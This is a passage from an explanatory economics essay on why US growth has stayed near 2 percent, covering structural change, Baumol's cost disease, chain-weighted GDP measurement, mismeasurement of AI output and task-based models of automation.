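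The same explanation may apply from about 1900, when school enrolment began to climb steeply and the share of engineers in the workforce was already rising. It does not cover the nineteenth century. The economic historian Paul David found that much of American growth then came from rising investment, which increased capital relative to output. That increase ended too, but growth did not fall, because gains from schooling and research replaced it. In his 2023 paper, Jones suggests that the arrival of a new, very widely used technology every few decades may have sustained the trend in a similar way. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, urges forecasters to respect a trend that has persisted through such dramatic changes. His advice has some force, because an economist who had done this accounting in 1900 might well have predicted a slowdown that never came. But the fact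 that new sources of growth replaced an old one once is weak evidence that it will happen again.

The shift from one source of growth to the next is less abrupt because each source takes effect slowly. Suppose a reform gives all new school leavers one more year of education than the previous generation had, and careers last 40 years. Average schooling then rises by a fortieth of a year annually. If a year of school raises output by 6 percent, the reform adds 0.15 percentage points to annual growth for four decades rather than raising output by 6 percent at once. Research also takes decades to have its full effect. When many such changes overlap, total growth is much smoother than the contribution from each. But overlap cannot explain why growth averaged 2 percent rather than 1 or 3, or why new sources of growth kept appearing.

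Schooling and research intensity could have risen because of a common cause. Jones conjectures that research intensity rose because the world economy became more open and more developed, which enlarged the market for new ideas. If larger markets also made education pay better, they would have raised schooling too, leaving only one steady trend to explain. But schooling rose more slowly for Americans born after 1950 while research intensity continued to climb, which is evidence against a single cause.

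The coincidence is also smaller than the straight line on the chart suggests. American growth has strayed from 2 percent for years at a time, so its sources never had to add up to exactly that figure. Losing the whole contribution of schooling would lower growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and economists would need about sixty years of data to confirm that fall because growth varies so much from year to year. Some sources of growth may therefore have weakened already without visibly changing the trend.

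### Untapped talent

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers by the OECD's count, or one or two for every thousand people. Jones sees the room to add more as the main reason, apart from AI, why growth might slow less than his accounting implies. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people. China and India each have more than that, and until recently both were too poor to contribute much to the frontier. With γ at one third, income would eventually be 44 percent higher if their development tripled the number of researchers, and 91 percent higher if it multiplied the number by seven. If half of either gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

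Part of this expansion has already happened in China, while India is at a much earlier stage. China had 6.4 million full-time-equivalent R&D workers in 2022, about twice as many as ten years earlier, according to a ministry report covered by the state broadcaster CGTN (2023). Fewer than half of China's R&D workers are researchers, compared with about two thirds in the OECD. China spent $1,028 billion on R&D in 2024 after adjusting for price differences, just above the American total of $1,009 billion, according to *NCSES's Discovery*, a publication of the American agency for science statistics.

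Rich countries waste talent too. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers that keep American women out of invention could raise growth by as much as 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. Bell, Chetty and colleagues found that children who grow up around inventors are much more likely to become inventors. Girls, and children from poor neighbourhoods, get less of this exposure, even when their mathematics scores are as high as other children's.

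If both gains came in full, they would add 0.5 to 0.7 points a year for a century. Adding the 0.3 points from population growth would bring total growth to between 0.8 and 1 percent a year, at best half of what Americans are used to. Even the 0.3 points are uncertain, because population growth is slowing. And the gains from new talent would run out once women, and people in China and India, were as likely to do research as men in rich countries are now.

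## How can growth stay steady while workers move between industries?

Growth accounting of this kind treats the economy as if it made a single product, but productivity grows at very different rates in farming, manufacturing and services. Economists call the movement of workers from farming to manufacturing and then to services structural change. *Structural transformation without industrialization* (Gollin, 2018) describes it as the usual historical path of growing economies. Structural change makes steady growth harder to explain, because average productivity growth should drift towards the rate in the industries that gain workers.

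### Why workers change industries

Workers move between industries partly because people buy different things as they get richer. Richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on health care, education and travel. Workers would follow this spending even if productivity rose equally fast in every industry.

The other reason workers move is that productivity rises faster in some industries than in others. A product that becomes easier to make also becomes cheaper relative to others, and the effect on employment depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε) between products. Suppose refrigerator workers become twice as productive and the lower price leads households to buy 20 percent more refrigerators. The industry then needs 40 percent fewer workers, which is the case where ε is below 1. When ε is above 1, so many buyers switch to the cheaper product that its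 makers need more workers. *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) gives the example of typewriters and word processors. Broad groups such as goods and services are poor substitutes for each other, so workers leave the group whose productivity rises faster.

Economists disagree about which force matters more, partly because they count industries in different ways. A restaurant meal can count entirely as a service, or the farmer's part of its value can count as agriculture. Berthold Herrendorf, Richard Rogerson and Ákos Valentinyi found in 2013 that rising income explains most of the American shift under the first method, while relative prices explain most of it under the second.

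### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that the movement of workers between industries would slow growth. A nurse can't care for many more patients an hour than a nurse could decades ago, but hospitals must raise nurses' pay roughly in line with factory pay or lose them. Nursing care therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people want about as much of it as before, it takes up a growing share of spending and employment. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

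Growth in the whole economy's productivity is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of spending:

aggregate growth = (share of fast sector × its growth) + (share of slow sector × its growth)

Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in one sector and 1 percent in the other. If each sector receives half of spending, aggregate growth is 2 percent. When the slow sector's share reaches 80 percent, aggregate growth is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 percent, although neither sector has slowed. As that share keeps rising, aggregate growth approaches 1 percent. Baumol was thinking of services whose productivity hardly rises, so aggregate growth would eventually fall almost to zero.

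The speed of this drift depends on ε. If income doesn't affect how people divide their spending, Ngai and Pissarides's model gives a simple rule:

growth of slow-sector employment relative to fast-sector employment = (1 − ε) × gap in productivity growth

In the example the gap is two percentage points. The slow sector's share takes about 70 years to go from 50 to 80 percent if ε is zero, meaning that people always buy the two products in the same proportions, and about 140 years if ε is one half. Baumol assumed fixed proportions. But Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, found in American industry data for 1948–2001 that the real output of stagnant industries fell relative to the rest as their prices rose, which suggests that the slow sector's share grows more slowly than Baumol's argument implies.

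The movement of labour alone would therefore slow growth gradually. Economists have had to add further assumptions to derive a steady growth rate from this movement.

### Steady growth from changing tastes

*Beyond Balanced Growth* (Kongsamut, Rebelo and Xie, 2001) presents a model in which labour leaves agriculture while the economy as a whole grows steadily. Productivity rises at the same rate in every sector, so workers move only because households buy different things as their incomes rise. Households must buy a minimum amount of food before anything else. They also get some services, such as cooking and care at home, without paying, so they buy few services until they are richer.

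Suppose the minimum amount of food costs $500 a year and the free services are worth $500. Beyond these amounts, households divide their spending in fixed proportions: 10 percent on food, 20 percent on manufactured goods and 70 percent on services.

| Yearly spending | Food (percent) | Manufactured goods (percent) | Services bought (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
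| $100,000 | 10.5 | 20 | 69.5 |

Growth is steady only if the food households need and the services they get free have exactly the same value at market prices. The need for food makes it hard for poor households to save, so on its own it would make the saving rate rise as the country grew richer. Free services have the opposite effect. When the two values are equal, these effects cancel out and households save as if neither existed.

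Nothing in the economy makes the two values equal. They depend on prices, which depend on technology, so the condition requires people's tastes to match the production methods of their time. The model also fits the facts badly in other ways. In the model, spending shares almost stop changing at high incomes, but American services kept expanding. The model's share of manufactured goods never changes, although manufacturing employment rose and then fell. Relative prices also stay constant in the model, which rules out Baumol's problem.

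### Steady growth measured in machines

Ngai and Pissarides instead assume that income has no effect on how people divide their spending, that productivity grows at different rates across sectors, and that ε is below 1. In their model, workers move to the sectors where productivity grows slowest, as Baumol argued. Yet total output, capital and consumption grow at the same constant rate when measured in units of the investment good, meaning the machines and other equipment that make up the capital stock.

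Suppose the fast sector in the earlier example also makes the machines. Workers can change jobs, so both sectors pay the same wage, which rises by 3 percent a year measured in machines. Total income per worker, measured the same way, also grows by 3 percent a year, however many people work in services. But the price of services measured in machines rises by 2 percent a year, so someone who spends 80 percent of their income on services can buy only 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 percent more each year. This is the same slow growth as in Baumol's calculation. Growth in the same economy is therefore steady when income is measured in machines, but slows when it is measured by what people can buy.

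The full model adds capital and needs several conditions for growth to stay steady. Productivity in making capital goods must grow at a constant rate, though it can grow unevenly elsewhere. Production in every sector must respond to capital in the same way. Households must also save the same share of their income whatever the interest rate, because the return on saving, measured in what people consume, falls as spending shifts to services. Many estimates suggest that this share does vary with the interest rate, although Ngai and Pissarides calculate that growth would change only very slowly if this condition failed.

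The model's predictions about employment have fairly good support. Industries whose relative prices rise tend to gain workers, and the shares of goods and services change much less when economists measure them in quantities than in money. The assumption that income doesn't matter has weaker support, because richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on services.

Ngai and Pissarides also point out that Baumol left capital out of his analysis. Suppose TFP in making machines grows by 2 percent a year and capital's share of income is one third. Machines per worker then grow by 3 percent a year in every sector, which adds one percentage point to growth in output per worker, even where TFP doesn't improve. Cheaper machines keep output per worker growing in stagnant services, but they don't stop aggregate growth from slowing as those services expand.

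Official statistics measure everything people buy and use chain-weighting, which updates the weights every year as spending shifts. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) show that such statistics would record a slowdown in a model of this type if the price of consumption, relative to investment goods, rose faster and faster. Structural change produces that acceleration, because the services whose prices rise fastest take up a growing share of consumption. Ngai and Pissarides had earlier charted their measure of American income per person since 1929 against the official one and found the two virtually indistinguishable. This is weak evidence that the two measures grow at the same rate, because such charts hide gradual changes in growth.

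Growth in American GDP per worker slowed from 2.7 percent a year in 1947–1967 to 1.4 percent in 1967–1987, 1.7 percent in 1987–2007 and 1.1 percent in 2007–2017. Herrendorf and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that it can produce a slowdown. But structural change is gradual, so it can't explain why growth almost halved between the first two periods and then partly recovered. GDP per capita slowed less than GDP per worker in those years because a rising share of the population took paid jobs.

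### Two further models

Daron Acemoglu and Veronica Guerrieri proposed a different cause of structural change in 2008. Some industries rely more on capital than others, so their output per worker rises more when capital per worker rises. If capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, output per worker grows half a percentage point faster in an industry where capital's share of income is one half than in one where it is one quarter. With ε below 1, labour and capital both move away from the industry that relies more on capital. Growth becomes exactly steady only in the distant future, when one sector dominates the economy. Until then it is close to steady, and for plausible figures the interest rate and capital's share of income change little.

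American employment has grown faster in industries that use less capital, as the model predicts, but this effect is probably secondary. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Christopher Herrington found in 2015 that differences in technical progress between agriculture, manufacturing and services explain most of the postwar American shift, and that other differences in technology matter much less.

In 2014, Timo Boppart combined the effects of income and prices. In his model, richer households always spend a smaller share on goods than poorer ones, and this effect doesn't fade at high incomes, as it does in the model of Kongsamut and colleagues. Steady growth requires a special form of household preferences, in which the same number determines both how spending shifts with income and how willing people are to postpone consumption. Productivity must also grow at a constant rate within each sector. Boppart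 found that income and prices were about equally important in moving American spending from goods to services after World War II, and the model also fits differences between rich and poor households. It is the best supported of the four models, but here too growth is constant only when measured in units of the investment good. Growth in people's real consumption slows as services take a larger share of spending.

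*The Stable Transformation Path* (Buera, Kaboski and colleagues, 2024) avoids such special conditions by dropping the requirement that growth be steady. It defines a path for economies whose growth rate and mix of industries keep changing. An earlier version describes the conditions that standard models need for balanced growth as "knife-edge and counterfactual", meaning that they hold only for exact values, which conflict with the data. On this view, growth happened to stay roughly steady during structural change, and the models don't explain why it should.

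### How much has the shift to services slowed growth?

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, used data on 63 American industries to measure how much structural change slowed productivity growth. They calculated how fast productivity would have grown if each industry had kept its average 1948–1952 share of the economy while its productivity grew as it actually did. The slowdown is the difference between this rate and actual growth.

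| Period | Actual TFP growth (percent a year) | Drag on TFP growth (percentage points) | Drag on labour productivity growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
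| 1949–2019 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Negative figures mean that structural change raised growth. Duernecker and colleagues suspect that the oil price shocks caused the odd result for the 1970s. Over the whole period, the drag on labour productivity was smaller than the drag on TFP for two reasons. Many slow-growing industries had high output per unit of labour, so workers who moved there raised the average at first. Many of them also added capital faster than other industries.

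Without structural change, labour productivity would have been 11 percent higher by 2019. That is a considerable loss of income, but it slowed growth by an average of 0.16 percentage points a year, which is far too small to stand out in American growth data.

The drag also explains little of the change in growth over time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, TFP growth fell by 0.82 points and the drag increased by 0.27, so structural change accounts for about a third of the slowdown. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, TFP growth fell by about half while the drag hardly changed. Most of that decline therefore came from slower growth within industries.

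Nordhaus's estimates for 1948–2001 are higher, between 0.27 and 0.89 points a year depending on the method. His period leaves out the last two decades, when the drag was weaker, and he did not adjust hours of work for skill. He also compared the industries of the first years directly with those of the last, which makes the effect look larger. Vollrath estimates that the shift to services explains 0.20 points of the slowdown after 2000, which is closer to the lower figures. *Why is productivity slowing down?*, a review of the recent slowdown in several rich countries, finds only that movement between sectors may have played a role in some of them.

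All these estimates depend on how well statisticians measure services. In the data, American restaurants and bars became 0.5 percent less productive every year for seven decades. If part of that decline appears only because the figures miss improvements in food and service, the drag on growth is smaller than estimated.

### The gain from leaving farms

Structural change can also raise growth, because workers produce more in some industries than in others. A worker who moves to a more productive industry raises average output at once, even if productivity grows slowly there. In the United States, the largest gain of this kind came from workers leaving farms.

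Suppose a farm worker produces half as much as any other worker. With two thirds of workers on farms, as in 1840, average output per worker is 67 percent of the level outside farming. With 2.4 percent on farms, as in 2000, it is 99 percent. The move off farms would have raised output per worker by almost half, or about 0.25 percentage points a year for 160 years.

That is about as large as the later drag from services, but the two came at different times. Around half of American workers were in farming in 1870 and about an eighth in 1950. On the same assumption, the move out of farming added almost 0.3 points a year to growth between those dates, but only 0.1 points a year from 1950 to 2000. If services caused little drag before 1950, the smaller gain from farming and the drag from services together should have slowed growth by 0.3 to 0.4 points after 1950. But average growth was faster after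 1929 than before, so other sources must have more than made up the difference.

The size of the gain from workers leaving farms is uncertain. Farm workers often had less schooling, and some worked fewer hours over the year, so those who left did not necessarily become as productive as the average city worker. Douglas Gollin, David Lagakos and Michael Waugh found in 2014 that adjusting for hours and schooling narrows the productivity gap between farms and other industries but leaves it large, especially in poor countries. The estimates of Duernecker and colleagues probably miss much of the gain because they weight hours by pay, so an hour of low-paid farm work counts as less labour.

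Countries that catch up quickly go through these movements in a few decades. Buera and colleagues estimate that structural change can account for a quarter of growth in "miracle" economies, though their model does not explain growth in the early industrial period. In the United States, little of this gain remains. Moving every remaining farm worker to an average job elsewhere would give a one-time increase in output of about 1 percent.

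### Will the drag continue?

Most of the past drag on growth came from the shift from goods to services, and goods now make up only about a fifth of the American economy. Between 1947 and 2019, labour productivity grew by 2.05 percent a year in goods and 1.24 percent in services. If those rates continued and the remaining fifth also moved to services, aggregate growth would fall by another 0.16 percentage points.

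The future drag therefore depends mainly on what happens within services, where productivity growth varies widely. It averaged 4.7 percent a year in broadcasting and telecommunications and 4.5 percent in air transport, but only 0.1 percent in hospitals and nursing homes. Duernecker and colleagues divide services into a "progressive" group, with productivity growth of 2.35 percent a year, and a "stagnant" group, with 0.33 percent. CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown* reports that this division captures most of the past effect of structural change on productivity. If stagnant services made up the whole economy, growth would fall almost as far as Baumol feared.

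Duernecker and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because they find that the two groups of services can replace each other fairly easily, with an ε above 1. When stagnant services become more expensive, people buy more progressive ones instead. Richer people do want more stagnant services, but in the model those services take over only if their productivity grows fast enough to limit the rise in their price. The simulations therefore show a smaller drag on growth in the future than in the past.

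Both household surveys and aggregate data support a high ε between the two groups. The stagnant group's share of services spending also stopped rising in the 1970s, although its relative price kept rising. But between the first and second halves of the period, 11 service industries moved from the progressive group to the stagnant one, and only 4 moved the other way. If more industries become stagnant, growth could slow even if spending patterns stay the same.

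The forecast may not apply to other rich countries either. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the drag to shrink quickly in the United States, but not in Europe, because some stagnant services have expanded much more there.

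## How much of the steadiness comes from the way real GDP is measured?

Baumol argues that each industry counts towards growth in proportion to what people spend on it. If a product becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, its weight falls towards zero, however useful it is. Some writers conclude that real GDP would grow smoothly even if technology advanced in leaps.

### From fixed prices to chain-weighting

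Statisticians can't add haircuts to computers directly, so they add up their values. To compare years without counting inflation, they value each year's output at the same prices. Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used the prices of a single base year, which it moved forward about every five years.

When real GDP is measured at the prices of a fixed base year, its growth rate depends on the year chosen. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the American economy grew in 1998 by 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Products whose relative prices fall tend to have the fastest-growing sales, and old prices give them a large weight. Economists call the resulting overstatement of growth substitution bias. It became worse in the mid-1980s, when the BEA began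 to adjust computer prices for quality and found that the price of a given amount of computing power was falling very fast. Each new base year then lowered the growth already reported for recent years.

Since 1996, the BEA has used chain-weighting. It calculates each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and takes the geometric average of the two. It then links the yearly growth rates into a series. Each year's rate is very close to the average growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by the product's share of spending, which changes every year.

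One method can show growth speeding up while the other does not. In *Chain-weighting*, a 1995 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Steindel imagined an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Potato chip production starts at 10,000 bags. Every five years, it rises by 1,000 bags, computer production doubles, and the price of a computer halves. The table shows growth over each five-year period, in percent.

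| Period | At 1977 prices | At 1992 prices | Chain-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | 40.0 | 13.1 | 32.5 |
| 1982–1987 | 52.4 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| 1987–1992 | 65.6 | 18.1 | 23.3 |

Growth accelerates when it is measured at fixed prices, because computers make up a growing share of the total. Chain-weighted growth slows, because the price of chips rises and computers' share of spending falls from a third to less than a fifth.

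The change of method had a similar effect on US growth figures. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, found that using fixed prices had understated growth in earlier postwar expansions and overstated it in the 1990s. Together, these errors had inflated growth in the 1990s relative to earlier expansions by about one percentage point. The choice of index can therefore change the measured long-run trend by more than many of the effects economists look for in it.

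### Computers and haircuts

Suppose an economy produces only haircuts and computers. At first, people buy 50 haircuts at $20 and one computer at $1,000, so they spend half their money on each. Over the next 40 years, the price of a computer falls a thousandfold, to $1, while the price and number of haircuts stay the same. Growth in real GDP then depends on how many more computers people buy. The chain-weighted figures assume that prices and quantities change at constant percentage rates.

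| Increase in computers bought | Final spending on computers | Rise in GDP at early prices | Rise in GDP at late prices | Rise in chain-weighted GDP | Chain-weighted growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $10 | 5.5 times | 1.01 times | 1.4 times | 0.9 |
| 100 times | $100 | 50.5 times | 1.10 times | 3.3 times | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times | $1,000 | 500.5 times | 2.0 times | 31.6 times | 9.0 |

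If people go from one computer to 100, total output measured at early prices rises from $2,000 to $101,000, because each computer is worth $1,000. At late prices each computer is worth only $1, so output rises from $1,001 to $1,100.

Chain-weighted growth lies between these extremes and falls over time. The number of computers grows by about 12 percent a year throughout. At first, computers account for half of all spending, so GDP grows by about 6 percent a year. By the end, they account for 9 percent, and GDP grows by about 1 percent a year, even though computers are improving as fast as before.

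### Does real GDP miss technological revolutions?

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the best-known case that the steadiness comes from how real GDP is measured. He notes that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, yet a smartphone or a laptop would have cost at least a hundred times an average income then, if anyone could have made one at all. He attributes this to statisticians valuing past output at recent prices, at which even a huge increase in the number of transistors is worth little. Real GDP therefore mostly tracks the production of goods that technology has not transformed, and its smoothness is almost no evidence of whether technology advances smoothly. He expects GDP to look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because some goods would stay expensive and dominate the total.

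In the late-price column, GDP only doubles even when people buy a thousand times as many computers, which fits Wentworth's description well. But the BEA no longer calculates growth that way, and most other rich countries don't either. Wentworth knew about the American change and thought his conclusion still held. In the example, whether it holds depends on demand. Chain-weighted GDP hardly reflects the thousandfold fall in price if people buy only ten times as many computers, but it grows by 9 percent a year if they buy a thousand times as many.

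Ege Erdil, who writes about AI and economic growth, objected in the comments that these weights are correct. A price shows how much buyers value one more unit of a product compared with other things they could buy, so weighting by price correctly values a small increase in output at the time it happens. If additional computers remain very useful, people buy so many that spending on them doesn't fall, and computers keep their weight. When people always divide their spending in the same proportions, as in the last row of the table, chain-weighted GDP tracks their welfare perfectly.

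Erdil also argued that a fall in cost is a poor measure of importance. Nobody can make 2058 vintage wine today at any price, but it will probably be cheap in 2058. Its cost will then have fallen from infinity to a few dollars, but few people would consider that an important advance.

Wentworth replied that he was instead asking whether anyone could tell from the GDP curve that a technological revolution had taken place. He thought they couldn't, at least when the price of a product falls by more than purchases of it rise. But that condition also holds when people buy 100 times as many computers, and chain-weighted GDP then more than triples with no change in haircuts. Such a revolution would be visible in the curve for decades before it faded. Erdil is therefore right about what the weights measure, and Wentworth's claim holds only for products that people soon have enough of.

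The weight of computers in GDP rose in the late twentieth century, even though their price fell. In Steindel's data for 1985 to 1995, the price of office and computing equipment fell by 11 percent a year, while the quantity that firms bought rose by 21 percent a year. Firms' dollar spending on it therefore grew by almost 8 percent a year, faster than GDP. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* attributes a third of American TFP growth in the 1980s to this small sector.

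Wentworth's argument about the breadth of progress is better supported. In his example, brass becomes ten times cheaper, people buy five times as much of it, and nothing happens to apples, so output measured at the new prices rises by 36 percent. One reader calculated that output would have risen by 50 percent if apples and brass had both halved in price. Moderate progress in every industry can therefore raise GDP more than much faster progress in one. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, argues that technology advanced quickly in almost every major industry a century ago but mainly in computing in recent decades. If he is right, slower GDP growth reflects a real narrowing of progress.

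### What if new goods keep arriving?

A single revolution makes growth rise and then fade, so the weights alone can't produce a steady rate, but a succession of new products might. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, builds a model of this kind in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). He starts from the conditions under which real GDP consistently measures what people gain from consumption. Everyone must have the same tastes and divide their budget in the same way whether rich or poor. Real people don't meet these conditions, since the poor spend a far larger share of their income on food than the rich do.

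Without those conditions, growth can fall because life has improved. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its output rises by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. Food output keeps growing as before, and people now have music as well. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and real GDP growth drops towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same amount of food as if quartets had never existed, but real GDP would be permanently lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the order in which things happen as well as on what people end up with.

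Trammell's main model has an endless sequence of goods. Productivity in making each good rises faster and faster until the good becomes free, which happens at a different date for each one. People can get only limited satisfaction from any one good, so they take all they want of the free ones and spend their money on those that are still scarce, much as readers can get Chaucer for free but pay for new books.

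In this model the growth rate never changes. The table shows why, using a time scale on which GDP grows by 2 percent a year. On that scale, people start buying each good 200 years before it becomes free.

| Years until the good becomes free | Weight in spending (average good = 1) | Growth in quantity (percent a year) | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.38 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
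| 20 | 0.92 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

Output of the good that is about to become free is growing explosively, but people spend little on it. They spend most of their money on the middle-aged goods, whose output grows slowly. Trammell tentatively suggests that a process roughly like this helps explain why growth in frontier economies has been nearly constant. He cites work by James Bessen, who found that several important kinds of goods took a rising and then a falling share of spending as they became more abundant.

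In the model, an acceleration within each good does not show up in GDP growth. But if the whole sequence sped up so that goods became free twice as often, GDP growth would double. Growth is steady in the model because it assumes that new goods follow one another at an even pace, which is much of what a theory of steady growth needs to explain.

For GDP growth to stay low while technology speeds up, the new technology would also have to change what people buy. Trammell gives two reasons why it might. More products may spread researchers more thinly, so that each product improves more slowly. And where producers learn mainly by making things, a new product may improve slowly at first because they have made so little of it. He concludes that real GDP growth could barely change, or even fall, while technology accelerates enormously. But he also thinks growth could rise to far more than ten times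 today's rate, and gives even odds that it will peak at or below that level.

Trammell accepts that real GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries in the same year, or different periods in one country's history, but he doubts that it is a good way to compare possible futures. A historian can therefore trust statistics showing that Americans are much richer than they were in 1870, but can't infer from steady growth that inventions arrived at a constant pace.

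### Has unmeasured quality hidden a change in growth?

Chain-weighting is only as accurate as the prices that go into it. If a new phone costs as much as last year's but does more, statisticians should record a fall in price. When they miss part of the improvement, they overstate inflation and understate growth. Consumer price indexes are the main source of such errors, because the BEA uses them to adjust about three quarters of consumer spending for inflation.

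Overstating inflation by the same amount every year lowers measured growth but doesn't make it any more or less steady. The error can hide a slowdown or an acceleration only if it changes over time. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. The Brookings Institution's *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (2018) updated the estimate to 0.85 points. Chain-weighting keeps part of this error out of GDP. The decline in the error is small, and it should have made recorded growth slightly faster.

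Mismeasurement explains little of the recent slowdown in growth. In 2019 Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated that statisticians missed at least 0.6 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013 when new producers replaced old ones, and that this error grew only slightly towards the end. By Vollrath's figures, American growth slowed by 1.25 points after 2000, so the error would have had to grow by about that much to create the whole slowdown. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf concluded in 2016 that errors in measuring information technology mattered more before the slowdown than after it.

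The evidence for earlier periods is much thinner. William Nordhaus showed in 1996 that conventional price indexes had missed most of the fall in the cost of artificial light since 1800. Robert Gordon argues that official statistics missed more of the benefits of electric light, running water and the car than they have of recent inventions. If he is right, growth in the early and middle twentieth century was faster than measured, and the slowdown since then has been larger than measured.

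Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure changes in well-being without price indexes. They infer these changes from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, since a better life is worth more to protect. By this method, the value of an American's lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest it only about doubled. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they use, the same method shows a fall of more than half. Because the result depends so heavily on the interest rate, it can't yet settle whether growth has been steady.

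AI may make errors in the statistics more important. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes findings by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put American AI output at about $250 billion in 2025, growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality. The official figures include the money spent on AI but miss most of the improvement in quality. The missing output is hard to measure because a system that does 27 times as much computing is not necessarily worth 27 times as much to its users.

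Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes a more ordinary accounting problem. American firms such as Nvidia design AI chips but have them made abroad and sell them there, and the statistics miss much of the value of the design work. Epoch AI estimates that this lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points and warns that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. If the error grows that quickly, it could hide a real acceleration in growth.

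### How much of the pattern is an artefact?

The methods used to measure real GDP don't force growth towards 2 percent. The same methods show the collapse of the Great Depression, Japan's rapid catch-up and Argentina's long decline relative to richer countries. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that Britain's GDP per capita was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, which implies that it grew faster by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year for more than two centuries. Such differences are not just a product of the index. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combines consumption with leisure, inequality and life expectancy, and finds that the resulting measure of welfare is closely correlated with GDP per capita across countries, despite some large exceptions.

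Even a dramatic advance in technology affects measured growth only in proportion to what people spend on it. This is why a million-fold improvement in chips never produced anything like a million-fold rise in GDP, and why the growth record is smoother than the history of technology. But measurement can't account for all of the steadiness, because steady growth still requires regular improvements in the things that take up most of people's budgets.

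## Why has automation not raised the growth rate, and would AI be different?

For two centuries, machines have taken over work that people used to do. Combine harvesters replaced threshing by hand, and software replaced most typists and travel agents. In the simplest economic model of automation, growth speeds up as machines spread. Economists disagree about why growth has not sped up, and their forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it depend heavily on which explanation they accept.

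### Automation in the simplest model

In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, production consists of many tasks. People do each task until a machine for it has been invented and is cheaper than their labor. In the version that economists usually discuss, the elasticity of substitution (ε) between tasks is exactly 1. Output then follows the standard production function, in which α is capital's share of income. In this model α is also the share of tasks that machines do, so automation raises it.

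If TFP grows at a rate g and firms add machines whenever it pays to do so, output per worker grows at a rate of

g / (1 − α)

If TFP grows by 1.33 percent a year, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year when machines do a third of all tasks and by 4 percent when they do two thirds. Growth is faster in the second case because each improvement in technology leads firms to buy more machines, and those machines contribute to a larger part of production.

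The American record contradicts this. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimated how far automation has spread in private business. The last row of the table shows what Zeira's formula implies if TFP always grows by 1.33 percent a year.

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated (percent) | 33 | 55 | 72 | 81 |
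| Capital's actual share of income (percent) | 35 | 33 | 33 | 42 |
| Growth implied by Zeira's formula (percent a year) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

In the model, capital's share of income would also have risen to 81 percent. The estimates of automation are rough, but even half the measured increase would have raised growth to about 3 percent.

### Why growth could stay steady

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that new tasks appear as machines take over old ones. Repairing computers and filling in spreadsheets, for example, were not jobs in 1900. If new work for people appears as fast as machines take over existing work, α stays constant and so does growth. In their model, when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, wages fall relative to the cost of machines. This restores the balance by making it more profitable to invent work for people and less profitable to automate.

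That force seems to be weak or slow. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades partly to faster displacement of workers and slower creation of new tasks. In a survey of later research, Restrepo finds wide support for task models' predictions about displaced workers. But this evidence doesn't show that new tasks arrive as fast as steady growth requires.

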